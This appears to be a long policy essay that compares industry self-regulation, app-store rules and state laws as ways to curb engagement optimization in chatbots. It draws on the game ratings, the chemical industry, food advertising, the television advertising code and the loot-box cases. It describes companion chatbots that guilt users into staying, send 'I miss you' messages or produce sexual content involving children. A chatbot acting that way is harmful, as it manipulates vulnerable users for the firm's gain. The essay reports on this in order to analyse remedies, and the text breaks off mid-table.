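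The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began testing those policies after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School. It sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops alone to try to buy M-rated games. In the first survey, published in 2000, they succeeded 84% of the time, according to *FTC Survey*, a statement from the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body. The FTC reported rates of 69% in 2003, 42% in 2006 and 20% by 2008. The rate was 13% in both 2010 and 2013, according to ESRB (2013).

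The rule was easy to test by checking whether a 14-year-old could buy the game. Retailers who joined the board's retail council also accepted two undercover audits a year, and the government published results for individual chains. FTC (2009) reported that GameStop and Target had refused about nine in ten of the agency's shoppers, while Toys "R" Us had sold to 44% of them. A toy shop has good reason to avoid such publicity. In 2006, national sellers sold games to 35% of the teenage shoppers, while regional and local shops, which had less of a reputation to lose and attracted less scrutiny, sold to 63%.

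Publicity alone can't explain why game retailers did better than cinemas and sellers of films and music, because the FTC tested them all. In 2013, it found that 24% of teenagers could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, just under a third could buy a restricted DVD, and almost half could buy a CD with a warning label. Game retailers may have done better because their own council was also testing them between the FTC's surveys.

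Legal pressure eased in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent games to minors. Retailers were just as strict two years later, so their restraint didn't depend on the threat of state laws alone, though they still expected the FTC to check on them with undercover shoppers.

A shop loses few sales by refusing a teenager, since he can come back with a parent and adults can still buy the game. A harder test came in 2005, when players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, one of the best-selling games in the country. The board changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, and large chains, which generally didn't stock games with that rating, took it off their shelves until the publisher released a version without the scene. The chains were gatekeepers, companies whose permission a publisher needed to reach most of its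 customers, so the board's rating could be a serious penalty even for a hit.

The ratings otherwise left publishers free to make games as violent or as absorbing as they liked. A similar scheme for chatbots might keep children out of some apps, but it wouldn't change how firms design those apps for adults.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the American programme to 1989 and describes a collective action problem in which the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, but each company can still save money by being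 careless.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the codes overcame this temptation. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that they studied 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members of Responsible Care were improving their control of pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

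The comparison doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because companies chose whether to join. One with old plants or a bad reputation may have wanted the label most and found improvement hardest. But if the codes had strongly constrained members, those companies should at least have kept up with non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

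A trade association's main threat is to expel a member. Nash, in a volume published by the National Academies, explains that this may not deter anyone, because a company can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it. In the condition p × L > G, catching more offenders would have achieved little, because L, the loss from being expelled, was close to zero.

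In the early 2000s, the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their systems for managing safety and pollution. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report said his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He thinks successful schemes tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

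Certification is better than taking a company's word, but it mainly checks procedures. An auditor can confirm that a plant sets targets, keeps records and investigates accidents, even if its emissions barely change. A chatbot firm could earn a certificate for separating its engagement team from its model designers, as Lange proposes, and still release the model that does more to keep users talking.

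The industry says the programme works. 3E, a firm that sells chemical safety information, states in an article that the association's members are three times safer than chemical companies outside it, and credits Responsible Care. The programme may deserve some of the credit, but careful companies may also be more likely to join, and a comparison of accident rates can't separate the two effects. King and Lenox instead measured how quickly companies reduced pollution, and they did so before certification. It remains unclear how much certification changed what members released into the air and water.

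### The food advertising pledge

An industry body can also enforce a rule faithfully and achieve little because the companies wrote the rule to suit themselves. In 2006, large food companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, which BBB National Programs now runs. Members promise either not to advertise to children under 12 or to advertise to them only products that meet nutrition standards. Staff check the advertisements, and the initiative can expel a company or refer it to regulators. The initiative's own reports regularly show high compliance.

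At first, each company in the pledge chose its own standards, so it could set the sugar limit just above the amount in a cereal it wanted to promote. Common standards did not take effect until the end of 2013. The pledge also applies only to programmes with a large share of children in the audience, so an advertisement during a family talent show can fall outside it, even if more children watch the show than watch a cartoon.

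High compliance with an industry rule on advertising unhealthy food to children doesn't reliably show how much of that advertising children see. Chatbot firms would likewise have to decide which replies count as manipulative and which users count as vulnerable. If an industry body let each firm define those terms, it could report perfect compliance even if no firm had changed its product.

### A limit on advertising minutes

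The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade association that included the three big commercial networks, began running a code for television in 1952. Broadcasters made money from attention, as chatbot firms that sell advertising do, and the code limited how heavily they could exploit it. Judge Harold Greene described the scheme in detail in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982).

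Network affiliates could show nine and a half minutes of commercials in an hour of prime time, plus half a minute of promotions for other programmes. At other times they could show 16 minutes an hour. Children's programmes had separate limits of nine and a half minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. Independent stations had looser limits in prime time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) reprints the rules.

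The code also restricted how stations arranged the commercials. A network station could generally interrupt a one-hour prime-time programme at most four times, with at most four commercials in a row. An advertiser couldn't promote two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

Any station could subscribe, and in 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations did, accounting for about 85% of viewing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) put the subscription rate at over 93% among network affiliates in the 50 largest markets. Stations that stayed out therefore had limited ability to draw advertisers or viewers away from those that joined.

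The Code Authority, an office with a budget of about $770,000 a year, enforced the rules. It took random samples of stations' programme logs, covering one or two five-day periods a year. If a station ran too many commercials on just one day, the check had only about a 1% to 3% chance of including that day. But it would always catch a station that broke the limit every day, provided the log was accurate. Viewers, advertisers and rival stations could also time the commercials with a watch.

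Stations that complied could display the NAB's Seal of Good Practice, and a station found in "continuing, willful or gross violation" could lose it after a hearing. Losing the seal may have hurt a station commercially, since some advertisers said in a 1965 survey that they preferred stations that subscribed to the code. An official of the Code Authority told the broadcasting regulator that the mere power to threaten expulsion had an "inhibiting value", because a station would rather not have a reputation for resisting a good system.

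### Why broadcasters accepted the limit

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American television stations, could act if the voluntary rule failed. It twice declined to write its own rules on subjects the code covered because it thought the code was effective enough. It also counted compliance in a station's favour in some licence renewals, which mattered more than a seal because a station needed a licence to broadcast.

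Broadcasters may also have profited from the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every network would otherwise sell 12 minutes of commercials an hour at $100,000 a minute, earning $1.2 million an hour. If they all cut back to nine and a half minutes and the shortage raises the price to $130,000, each earns $1.235 million. If one network then cheats by going back to 12 minutes, and the price slips to $125,000, it earns $1.5 million while the others earn less than they did before the agreement. Firms X and Y faced the same dilemma, so the rule would need monitoring.

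The NAB denied that it had adopted the code for this purpose, and its officials swore that they wanted only to spare viewers from excessive advertising. But the association's own manual said that self-regulation "directly backstops sales departments' revenue producing", and staff memos from 1963 discussed the "revenue opportunities" in proposed time limits. Network executives had also told Congress that the amount of time available affected advertising rates.

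Chatbot firms could not count on the same reward. In the 1970s, a company that wanted to reach most American households in one evening had few alternatives to network television. Today, if all chatbot firms showed fewer advertisements, advertisers could buy space on Google search or Instagram instead, so prices might hardly rise. A subscription firm that reduced return visits would have no advertising to sell at a higher price. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a common cap can increase every firm's earnings, but only because it saves them the cost of making their services addictive.

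The code also left the networks free to compete for viewers' time. A network could schedule cliffhangers all evening, as long as it stayed within the limit on commercials. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be a limit on the number of advertisements per conversation, which is much easier to measure than how hard a firm tries to prolong the conversation.

### The antitrust case

In June 1979, the Justice Department sued the NAB under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. The department argued that the code restricted the supply of advertising time and suppressed competition among broadcasters, at advertisers' expense.

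American courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, and condemn them without measuring their effects or considering justifications. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which requires the court to examine whether the agreement actually restricts competition. An agreement to limit supply is usually illegal *per se*, because scarcity raises prices.

In March 1982, Greene held that the rule on short commercials was illegal *per se*. The rule forced a company that wanted to mention two products to buy 60 seconds when 30 might have been enough, which could add more than $100,000 to the price on a popular programme. Small companies suffered most, because they couldn't use part of a commercial for an established product to introduce a new one.

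He wanted a trial before ruling on the limits on advertising minutes, to establish whether the code had reduced supply and raised prices. Advertising might have been restricted even without a code, because an hour has only 60 minutes, the government licensed a limited number of stations, and the FCC already expected stations to serve the public interest.

The NAB had argued that the code was voluntary. Greene replied that subscribers were obliged to follow it and that the NAB could monitor and punish them, as it did monitor them. He added that the code had more visible sanctions than the usual anticompetitive agreement. In a footnote, he said that a purely advisory standard, which nobody promised to follow and nobody enforced, might be easier to defend. The monitoring and penalties that make firms' joint promise credible therefore also help to prove that it is an agreement.

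The NAB's other main defence was that the public benefited from having fewer commercials. Greene held that this didn't matter, even if it was true. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision about engineers who had refused to compete on price, a court could consider only an agreement's effect on competition. Only Congress, not judges or trade associations, could make an exception for some other public benefit.

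The two sides settled in July 1982, before the trial on advertising minutes could take place, and the settlement became final on 23 November. It barred the NAB for ten years from adopting or even suggesting any limit on the amount, length or placement of commercials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) described this as virtually what the government could have expected from a complete victory at trial. The NAB would also ask a higher court to vacate Greene's March order, and the government agreed not to oppose the request. The case is therefore an important warning to firms that want to limit themselves jointly, but it isn't a binding decision that a cap on minutes is illegal.

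### What happened to advertising time

The three television networks said the settlement would have no immediate effect, according to *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*, a November 1982 report by the news agency NZPA. The NAB gave up the whole code, including rules the government hadn't challenged. In January 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited* reported broadcasters' claims that most stations still followed the code, although the NAB had almost disbanded the office that enforced it.

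Over the following decades, the networks went far beyond the old limit. Next TV's *Ad Clutter Keeps Climbing* cites a study from the early 2000s that found about 17 minutes of commercials, promotions and public service announcements in each hour of network prime time, up 36% from a decade before, which implies about 12.5 minutes in the early 1990s. The code had allowed ten minutes, not counting public service announcements. The increase is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks, but those announcements are unlikely to account for the extra seven minutes.

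The Los Angeles Times' *TV networks load up on commercials* (2014) reports more recent figures from the ratings company Nielsen, which show that commercials on the broadcast networks rose from 13 minutes 25 seconds an hour in 2009 to 14 minutes 15 seconds in 2013. These figures are weaker evidence that stations exceeded the old limits, because they are for a typical hour rather than prime time, and the code had allowed 16 minutes an hour outside prime time.

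The end of the code was only one cause of the increase in commercials. The FCC also abandoned its own guideline of 16 minutes an hour in 1984. TIME's *As TV Commercials Increase, Ads Could Get Lost in the Crowd* attributes the increase to rising production costs and the loss of viewers to cable and the internet, which pushed networks to get more money from the programmes they had. A code might have failed under that pressure too.

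The government had told Greene that competition, including from cable and videotape, would restrain advertising at least as well as the code did, because viewers would leave stations that showed too much. Yet by 2013 cable channels were showing 15 minutes 38 seconds of advertising an hour, more than the broadcast networks. Viewers eventually got more choice, including channels and streaming services without advertisements, but they often had to pay for it.

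Congress restored the advertising limits only for children's programmes. The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped advertising during these programmes at ten and a half minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, close to the NAB's old figures. Broadcasters had already shown that they could operate under such limits, which presumably made it easier to write them into law.

### What rival chatbot firms may agree today

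The Sherman Act still applies to competitors that agree to limit what they offer. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to end every conversation after an hour, a court might see that as restricting the supply of a service people want. The firms could argue that they were protecting users' health, but Greene rejected that kind of defence. Anyone the agreement harmed could also sue for three times their losses.

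A ban on messages that make users feel guilty about leaving would be easier to defend. It wouldn't limit how much anyone can use a chatbot or what a firm can charge, and it may help customers choose between products on quality. But it would remove one way the firms compete, and the outcome would depend on evidence about its effects.

A shared test that imposes no limit would be safer for firms. Greene gave the example of plywood manufacturers who agree on standard types of wood, which lets customers compare prices. The Stanford workshop's report recommends shared benchmarks, which would similarly let people compare chatbots, and each firm would decide how to respond to a bad score.

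In September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. They will probably need more than similar public statements, because courts generally want evidence that rivals actually agreed. If chatbot firms signed a pact on engagement, the pact itself would be evidence of an agreement.

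Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can exchange test methods without a waiver but take a greater antitrust risk if they agree to withhold a product or feature. A waiver for safety talks wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to reduce daily use.

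*AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which the business group published in November, collected antitrust experts' views on such cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance would help firms with modest agreements, such as common tests. It would help less with a cap on use, because regulators can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could protect firms from those lawsuits.

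Rivals may still jointly ask Congress for a rule. The 1982 settlement expressly let broadcasters lobby together for limits on advertising, and let each station set its own limits. A chatbot firm that says it would limit engagement optimization if its competitors did the same could therefore campaign openly for a law that binds them all.

### The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative

BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs the food advertising pledge, is trying to build a scheme for chatbots. It started with a group of toy, game, food, streaming and advertising companies that spent 15 months working on the risks of generative AI for children. When it published the results in October 2025, it said the group would add researchers and other companies, and that its immediate interests included chatbots and companions (BBB National Programs, 2025).

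In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Engle makes the organization's case for what became the AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative. She argues that parental controls aren't enough because children can evade them or switch apps. She says leading AI companies should therefore set clear standards together and show that they follow them, without waiting for legislation.

The plan has two phases, which *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026) still labelled "proposed" in May. In the first, companies, child psychologists, AI safety experts and advocacy groups would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use. They would list the possible harms, set standards for chatbots' behaviour, and choose tests to measure how often harm occurs. In the second, the organization would publish the safeguards, persuade companies to adopt them, and create a third-party system to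 hold those companies to account.

Its list of risks includes compulsive use and unhealthy emotional attachment, so the safeguards could cover engagement optimization, but only for minors. Firms could still optimize for engagement as much as they liked with adults, who are the large majority of users at most firms.

No chatbot firm appears to have publicly joined the AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative, a project of the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, the BBB National Programs foundation. The project's web page of the same name mentions "AI companies" among the participants but names none, and invites interested organizations to arrange a phone call. *AI Chatbot Companions*, a 2026 article by the project's leader, Protzmann, also names no member. The initiative does not appear to have published its safeguards or said what would happen to a company that broke them.

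The chatbot industry may be losing the outside threat that brought companies into earlier schemes, because legislators have acted first. At least nine states had laws on chatbots and mental health by May 2026, and some restrict manipulative engagement techniques. A company that must obey those laws anyway may see little point in a voluntary code. Protzmann suggests that a company operating nationwide might still join because it may prefer one uniform standard to a different design for each state.

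If the initiative does attract members, it could use undercover testers, as the FTC did in shops. Testers could pose as 14-year-olds for several weeks and publish how often each company's chatbot tried to stop them from leaving. They could also test companies that never joined, just as the FTC sent teenagers into local shops as well as national chains.

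## Whether app stores enforce rules on the apps they sell

A chatbot firm can decline to join an industry body, but it can't easily avoid Apple and Google, whose stores supply most phone apps outside China. Either company can set a rule for every app in its store and remove those that break it. Chatbot firms wouldn't have to agree with one another, so they would face much less antitrust risk than if they signed a pact, and each would know that the rule bound its rivals too.

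The app stores' reach matters most for small companion apps. The stores offer almost 500 of them, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Few of these apps have a reputation to protect, and a voluntary scheme is unlikely to sign them all up, but each one needs a store's permission to be listed. Apple also has less to fear from competition than the chatbot firms do, because hardly anyone would switch phones to get a companion app that tries harder to keep them talking.

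Large firms take the threat of removal seriously. In 2015 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, threatened to remove Uber from the App Store unless it stopped secretly identifying individual iPhones, and Uber complied, the New York Times reported in 2017.

### Reasons for doubt

The stores take a share of what apps earn, and Apple's standard commission is 30%, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. In the earlier example of a $20-a-month subscription, a clingier personality raised the average stay from 10 months to 12.5. If the customer subscribed through the store and the standard commission applied, the store would earn $75 from that customer instead of $60.

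Companion apps bring Apple too little commission to matter much to it. Rauh and colleagues cite a forecast that the category would take in $120 million in 2025, which would have brought the stores $36 million at most. ChatGPT subscriptions are worth far more. But Apple earns no commission on advertisements, so it would lose nothing directly if people spent less time on an advertising-funded chatbot. Google is in a different position because it sells advertising inside other companies' apps.

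The store owners also have their own chatbots. Google has Gemini, and *Apple’s new App Review Guidelines clamp down on apps sharing personal data* (Perez, 2025) reported that Apple planned to introduce an AI-upgraded Siri in 2026. A limit on engagement techniques would restrict Gemini too unless Google exempted it, which would give rivals good grounds to complain.

A firm whose app is removed from a store can still reach people through a website. In its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". Developers in the European Union and Japan can also use alternative app marketplaces, where only some of the guidelines apply. Apple's ban on pornographic apps, for instance, doesn't apply in those marketplaces.

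Some users would leave regulated apps for less restricted ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as the most popular chatbot platforms became stricter, users they had banned looked for others with fewer restrictions. Dozens of home-made chatbot sites had appeared by then. The developer of one told the Bureau that he urgently needed to encrypt the sensitive messages people were sending, so users who leave a regulated app may also have less privacy.

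An app store's reviewers see the app but not how the firm trained or chose the model behind it. The firm can also replace that model on its own servers without sending Apple a new version of the app.

Apple also asks developers to give its reviewers a demo account for any app that requires a login. A dishonest firm could give that account a better-behaved chatbot than other users get. Before Cook's warning, Uber similarly programmed its app to hide the forbidden tracking on phones at Apple's headquarters.

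### One rule, three enforcers

A loot box is a video game purchase that gives the player a random reward. Apple, a British trade body and the Chinese government have each told companies to disclose the odds, so a store's enforcement can be compared with that of other bodies. Some companion apps also sell random rewards. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky's users could spend virtual money to draw cards of varying rarity.

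China began legally requiring games to disclose loot box odds in May 2017, and Apple added a similar worldwide rule to its store that December. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China in 2020. They found loot boxes in 91 games, of which 87 (95.6%) disclosed the odds.

The United Kingdom had no law requiring games to disclose loot box odds. *What are the odds?* (Xiao et al., 2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in June 2021. Of the 75 that contained loot boxes made by the game's developer, only 48 (64%) disclosed odds.

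Apple's rule covered both countries, so the comparison is between Apple's rule alone and Apple's rule backed by a law. The difference of almost 32 percentage points suggests that the law had a large effect. It isn't an exact measure of that effect, because the two charts contained different games and the surveys were a year apart.

The British government chose to rely on the industry to regulate loot boxes instead of passing a law. In July 2023 Ukie, the trade body for British games companies, published principles that included disclosing the odds. In *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund (2025) tested whether iPhone games followed these principles. Mobilegamer.biz reports that only 8.6% of the sampled games "consistently disclosed" the odds.

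| Who required disclosure | Games | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | UK, 2021 | 64.0% disclosed odds |
| Apple and Chinese law | China, 2020 | 95.6% disclosed odds |
| Apple and the British trade body | UK, published 2025 | 8.6% disclosed odds consistently |

A game that gave odds for some loot boxes but not others might have passed the earlier survey but would fail a test of consistency, so the low British figure doesn't show that disclosure collapsed after 2021. Ukie strongly disputes the study, saying that it used a narrow sample and covered a single platform. But even on a generous reading, the trade body's principles did not bring British games anywhere near full compliance.

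Ukie's response also shows why a developer might ignore it. When the principles came out, mobilegamer.biz reported that Ukie was threatening "severe fines" and "delisting", but Ukie now says it is "not a regulator" and has no formal powers to enforce them. Apple does have such powers. Xiao says he sent his research to both organizations in June 2024 and neither acted.

In the condition p × L > G, Apple's penalty, L, is very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game earns $10 million a month on iPhones and that hiding the odds adds 1%, or $100,000. If removal would cost the developer a month's income, even a 1% chance of it each month would cancel the gain. More than a third of the British games disclosed no odds, so their developers must have thought the risk was too small to cancel the gain, or not considered it.

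Apple could have enforced its rule on disclosing odds without relying on reviewers. It processes in-app purchases itself, so it could have asked developers to mark random rewards and blocked the sale of any without stated odds. It would still have had to catch developers who gave false answers, but none could have left out the odds by forgetting. Apple also had a financial reason not to enforce the rule strictly, since it takes a commission on every loot box.

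China's law produced much better compliance, but companies often followed only the letter of the rule. Only 5 of the 91 Chinese games and 1 of the 75 British games automatically displayed the odds of loot box rewards on the purchase page. In the others, players had to look for them. Disclosed odds can also mislead, because some games secretly raise the chance of a valuable reward as a player buys more boxes. Disclosure rules still allowed companies to sell loot boxes, which remained in most top games in both countries.

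### The tracking rule that held

Apple's record on tracking is much better. Since April 2021, its App Tracking Transparency system has required iPhone apps to ask permission, in a standard pop-up, before following a person across other companies' apps and websites. If the person declines, the app can't get the phone's advertising identifier, as MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $162 Million Fine Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025) explains. This code lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. The iPhone's operating system sends the app a row of zeros instead, so Apple doesn't have to catch the developer or decide whether the tracking was harmful.

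The rule was expensive for companies that sold targeted advertising. Facebook attacked it in full-page newspaper advertisements before it took effect. In February 2022 the company, by then called Meta, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had an incentive to overstate the loss, but it complied, as did everyone else who wanted the identifier. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), an automated log of policy changes, still lists the consent requirement in the June 2026 version.

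Companies found ways around the rule. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The new versions could no longer collect the identifier without permission, but many still gathered details that can help recognize a phone, such as its model and settings, a technique called fingerprinting. The researchers also found some apps using an identifier that a company had generated on its own servers. Apple prohibits this but can't block it from the phone.

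So the tracking rule worked where the operating system controlled access to what firms wanted, but firms could evade it where enforcement depended on inspecting their behavior. An iPhone could enforce some limits on chatbots through the same kind of control. It already delivers every notification, so it could block all but one a day from a companion app. But the chatbot's replies come from the firm's servers, and the phone can't distinguish a helpful follow-up question from one meant to keep someone talking.

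Apple's motives differed as well. It collects no commission on the targeted advertisements that the rule made less valuable, and it sells its own advertisements in the App Store. In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it carried out the rule between 2021 and 2023. LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million* (2025) reports that the authority accepted privacy protection as a legitimate aim but objected that Apple had made the process "artificially complex" for other companies' apps, which especially hurt smaller publishers, and had favoured its own advertising business.

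The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple a further €98.6 million that December. PPC Land's *Italy fines Apple €98.6 million for making developers ask users twice* suggests that part of the problem was duplication. Apple's pop-up didn't satisfy European privacy law, so developers had to ask users again for much the same permission.

Together the fines equaled about six hours of Apple's revenue, so they are unlikely to deter it from making rules in general. They do matter for a rule on chatbots, because Apple or Google would invite the same complaint if it restricted how other firms' chatbots say goodbye but exempted its own. A rule that applied equally to the store's own products and required no more than necessary would be much easier to defend.

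### What the stores ask of chatbots

Apple's requirements for chatbots are mostly about age and content. In July 2025 it replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025) reports that developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions about parental controls, what the app can do, violence, and medical or wellness material. They must consider assistants and chatbots when judging how much sensitive material an app contains, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. Developers who didn't answer risked being unable to submit updates.

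Apps that host user-made content must also have filters, a way to report offensive content, and a way to keep children from material above the app's age rating. These rules could cover platforms where people design characters for one another. Apple lets apps rely on a user's self-declared age. ConductAtlas reports that in June 2026 Apple also set out how it responds to user-made content that breaks the rules. Apple asks the developer to remove the content and submit a plan for improvement, and may take down the app if the response is inadequate.

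Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy explicitly covers apps that have chatbot conversation as a central feature. Developers must prevent their chatbots from producing prohibited material, such as content that exploits children or helps people deceive others. They must also include a button that lets users report offensive replies without leaving the app.

Neither Apple nor Google appears to limit how hard a chatbot may try to keep people talking. Google opens its policy by noting that developers may be adding AI models "to increase engagement and improve user experience". Both stores have general rules against deceiving customers. Apple's ban on promotional notifications without the user's consent comes closest to a limit on engagement optimization. But it isn't clear that an "I miss you" notification from a chatbot character counts as a promotion, and a developer could argue that it is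 part of the conversation the user signed up for.

### What gets an app removed

Apple has been willing to remove a substantial app from its store. In November 2026 it removed Talkie, a companion app owned by the Chinese company MiniMax, worldwide. Talkie had roughly 11 million monthly users across its app and website, and Talkie and its Chinese version together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

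But it acted only after ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked it for comment on an investigation. Parents in Australia and the United States had found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. The app carried an 18+ rating, but users reported their own ages.

The reporters had also seen company documents about engagement. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that users of Talkie and its Chinese version spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the documents showed a design meant to deepen users' emotional bonds. Apple gave sexual content as its reason for the removal and did not mention the time users spent or the design. Talkie's manipulative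 replies to goodbyes, which the 2025 audit of companion apps had recorded, also broke no rule that Apple had published.

After Apple removed Talkie from its store, the app was still available on the web and on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Copies already installed on iPhones also kept working. Removal therefore mainly hurt growth, and MiniMax could keep serving the users who were already attached. This is kinder to those users than a sudden shutdown, but it also makes L smaller.

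App stores have also removed other AI apps after journalists or watchdogs reported on them. Google took down SeaArt, a Chinese image generator, in 2025 after journalists found child sexual abuse content on it, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 47 apps in Apple's store that could produce fake nude images of real people. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that Apple removed 24 of them.

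The group tried again a few months later, searching both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". This time Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Both companies already banned such apps. Since Apple and Google missed apps that people could find by searching for "nudify", they are unlikely to notice a chatbot that makes people feel guilty about leaving.

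App stores also seem less likely to enforce their rules against large apps. Engadget reports that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including around 22,000 involving children. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X, but neither company appears to have done so.

Apple has acted much faster when its own income was at stake. In August 2020 it removed Fortnite, one of the world's most popular games, hours after the game's publisher added a way to pay that avoided Apple's commission. Fortnite's breach was deliberate and obvious, so the two cases aren't equivalent, but Apple can clearly enforce a rule against a popular app when it wants to.

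### A rule that a reviewer could test

Rauh and colleagues argue that app stores should have ways to protect consumers from bad practices in the services they offer. For chatbots, a store could begin with behaviour that a tester can recognize without knowing how the firm built the model. Such a rule might read:

> This rule applies to every app whose main purpose is conversation with a chatbot, including our own. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot may say goodbye in return, but it may not act hurt, ask the user to stay, or hint that it has something more to tell. The app may not send the user a message for the next 12 hours unless the user has asked for one. It may not reward people for using it on consecutive days, or take anything away because they missed a day. Four times a year, we will test each app from accounts that its developer can't identify, including some that are at least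 six months old. An app fails if more than six of 300 goodbyes lead to a forbidden reply. If an app fails twice in a row, we will stop new downloads and purchases until it passes.

Allowing six forbidden replies protects a firm whose model only occasionally breaks the rule. An app that broke it in 1% of its replies would pass about 97% of the time, while one that broke it in 5% would fail more than 99% of the time. An app with the 13.5% rate that the 2025 audit found for Chai would produce about 40 forbidden replies and fail, while Flourish would probably pass.

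Testing 500 apps this way would take 600,000 short conversations a year. A store could have a language model play the user, as the auditors did, and have people check a sample of the results and any app that failed. The tests would need to include older accounts because a firm could otherwise pass by giving every new account its most polite model for the first few weeks. Those older accounts would need some regular conversation to look real.

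Firms would still look for ways around the rule. A chatbot could give its hint one message earlier, when the user seems about to leave but hasn't yet said so. An app could replace a streak with a prize for visiting on any 20 days in a month. The store would have to revise the rule as these tricks appeared, which it can do faster than a legislature.

Stopping purchases as well as downloads would penalize an app more heavily than Talkie was, while letting existing users continue their conversations. The store would also lose its commission, so Apple and Google might hesitate to impose this penalty on ChatGPT. They could make it harder for themselves to hold back by publishing every app's test results, including Gemini's, as the Federal Trade Commission did for the shops that sold violent games to teenagers.

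## Whether laws and lawsuits change how chatbots are built

A law can bind every chatbot firm that serves a state's residents, including firms that avoid the app stores and ignore industry bodies. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) counted twelve American states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All twelve require firms to remind users that they are talking to software and to direct people in crisis to help. These requirements may save lives, but a firm can meet them and still choose whichever version of its model brings more people back.

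New York's law, which the governor signed in May 2025, goes no further than that. Its reminders appear every three hours and are for adults as well as children. Some other states limit engagement itself, but almost always only for minors.

### What the state laws say about engagement

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its one rule on engagement requires firms to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. TikTok's hourly prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, so a reminder every three hours is unlikely to do much.

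The state's second law, SB 1119, is much stricter. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits under-18s to an hour per session and two hours a day in total on a firm's chatbots. Push notifications and most memory of past conversations will be off, and only a parent can change these settings. Firms must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

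Washington and Oregon wrote their rules around manipulation instead of time.

| Law | Limits on engagement | Who is protected | Who can sue, and for what | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours | Known minors | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
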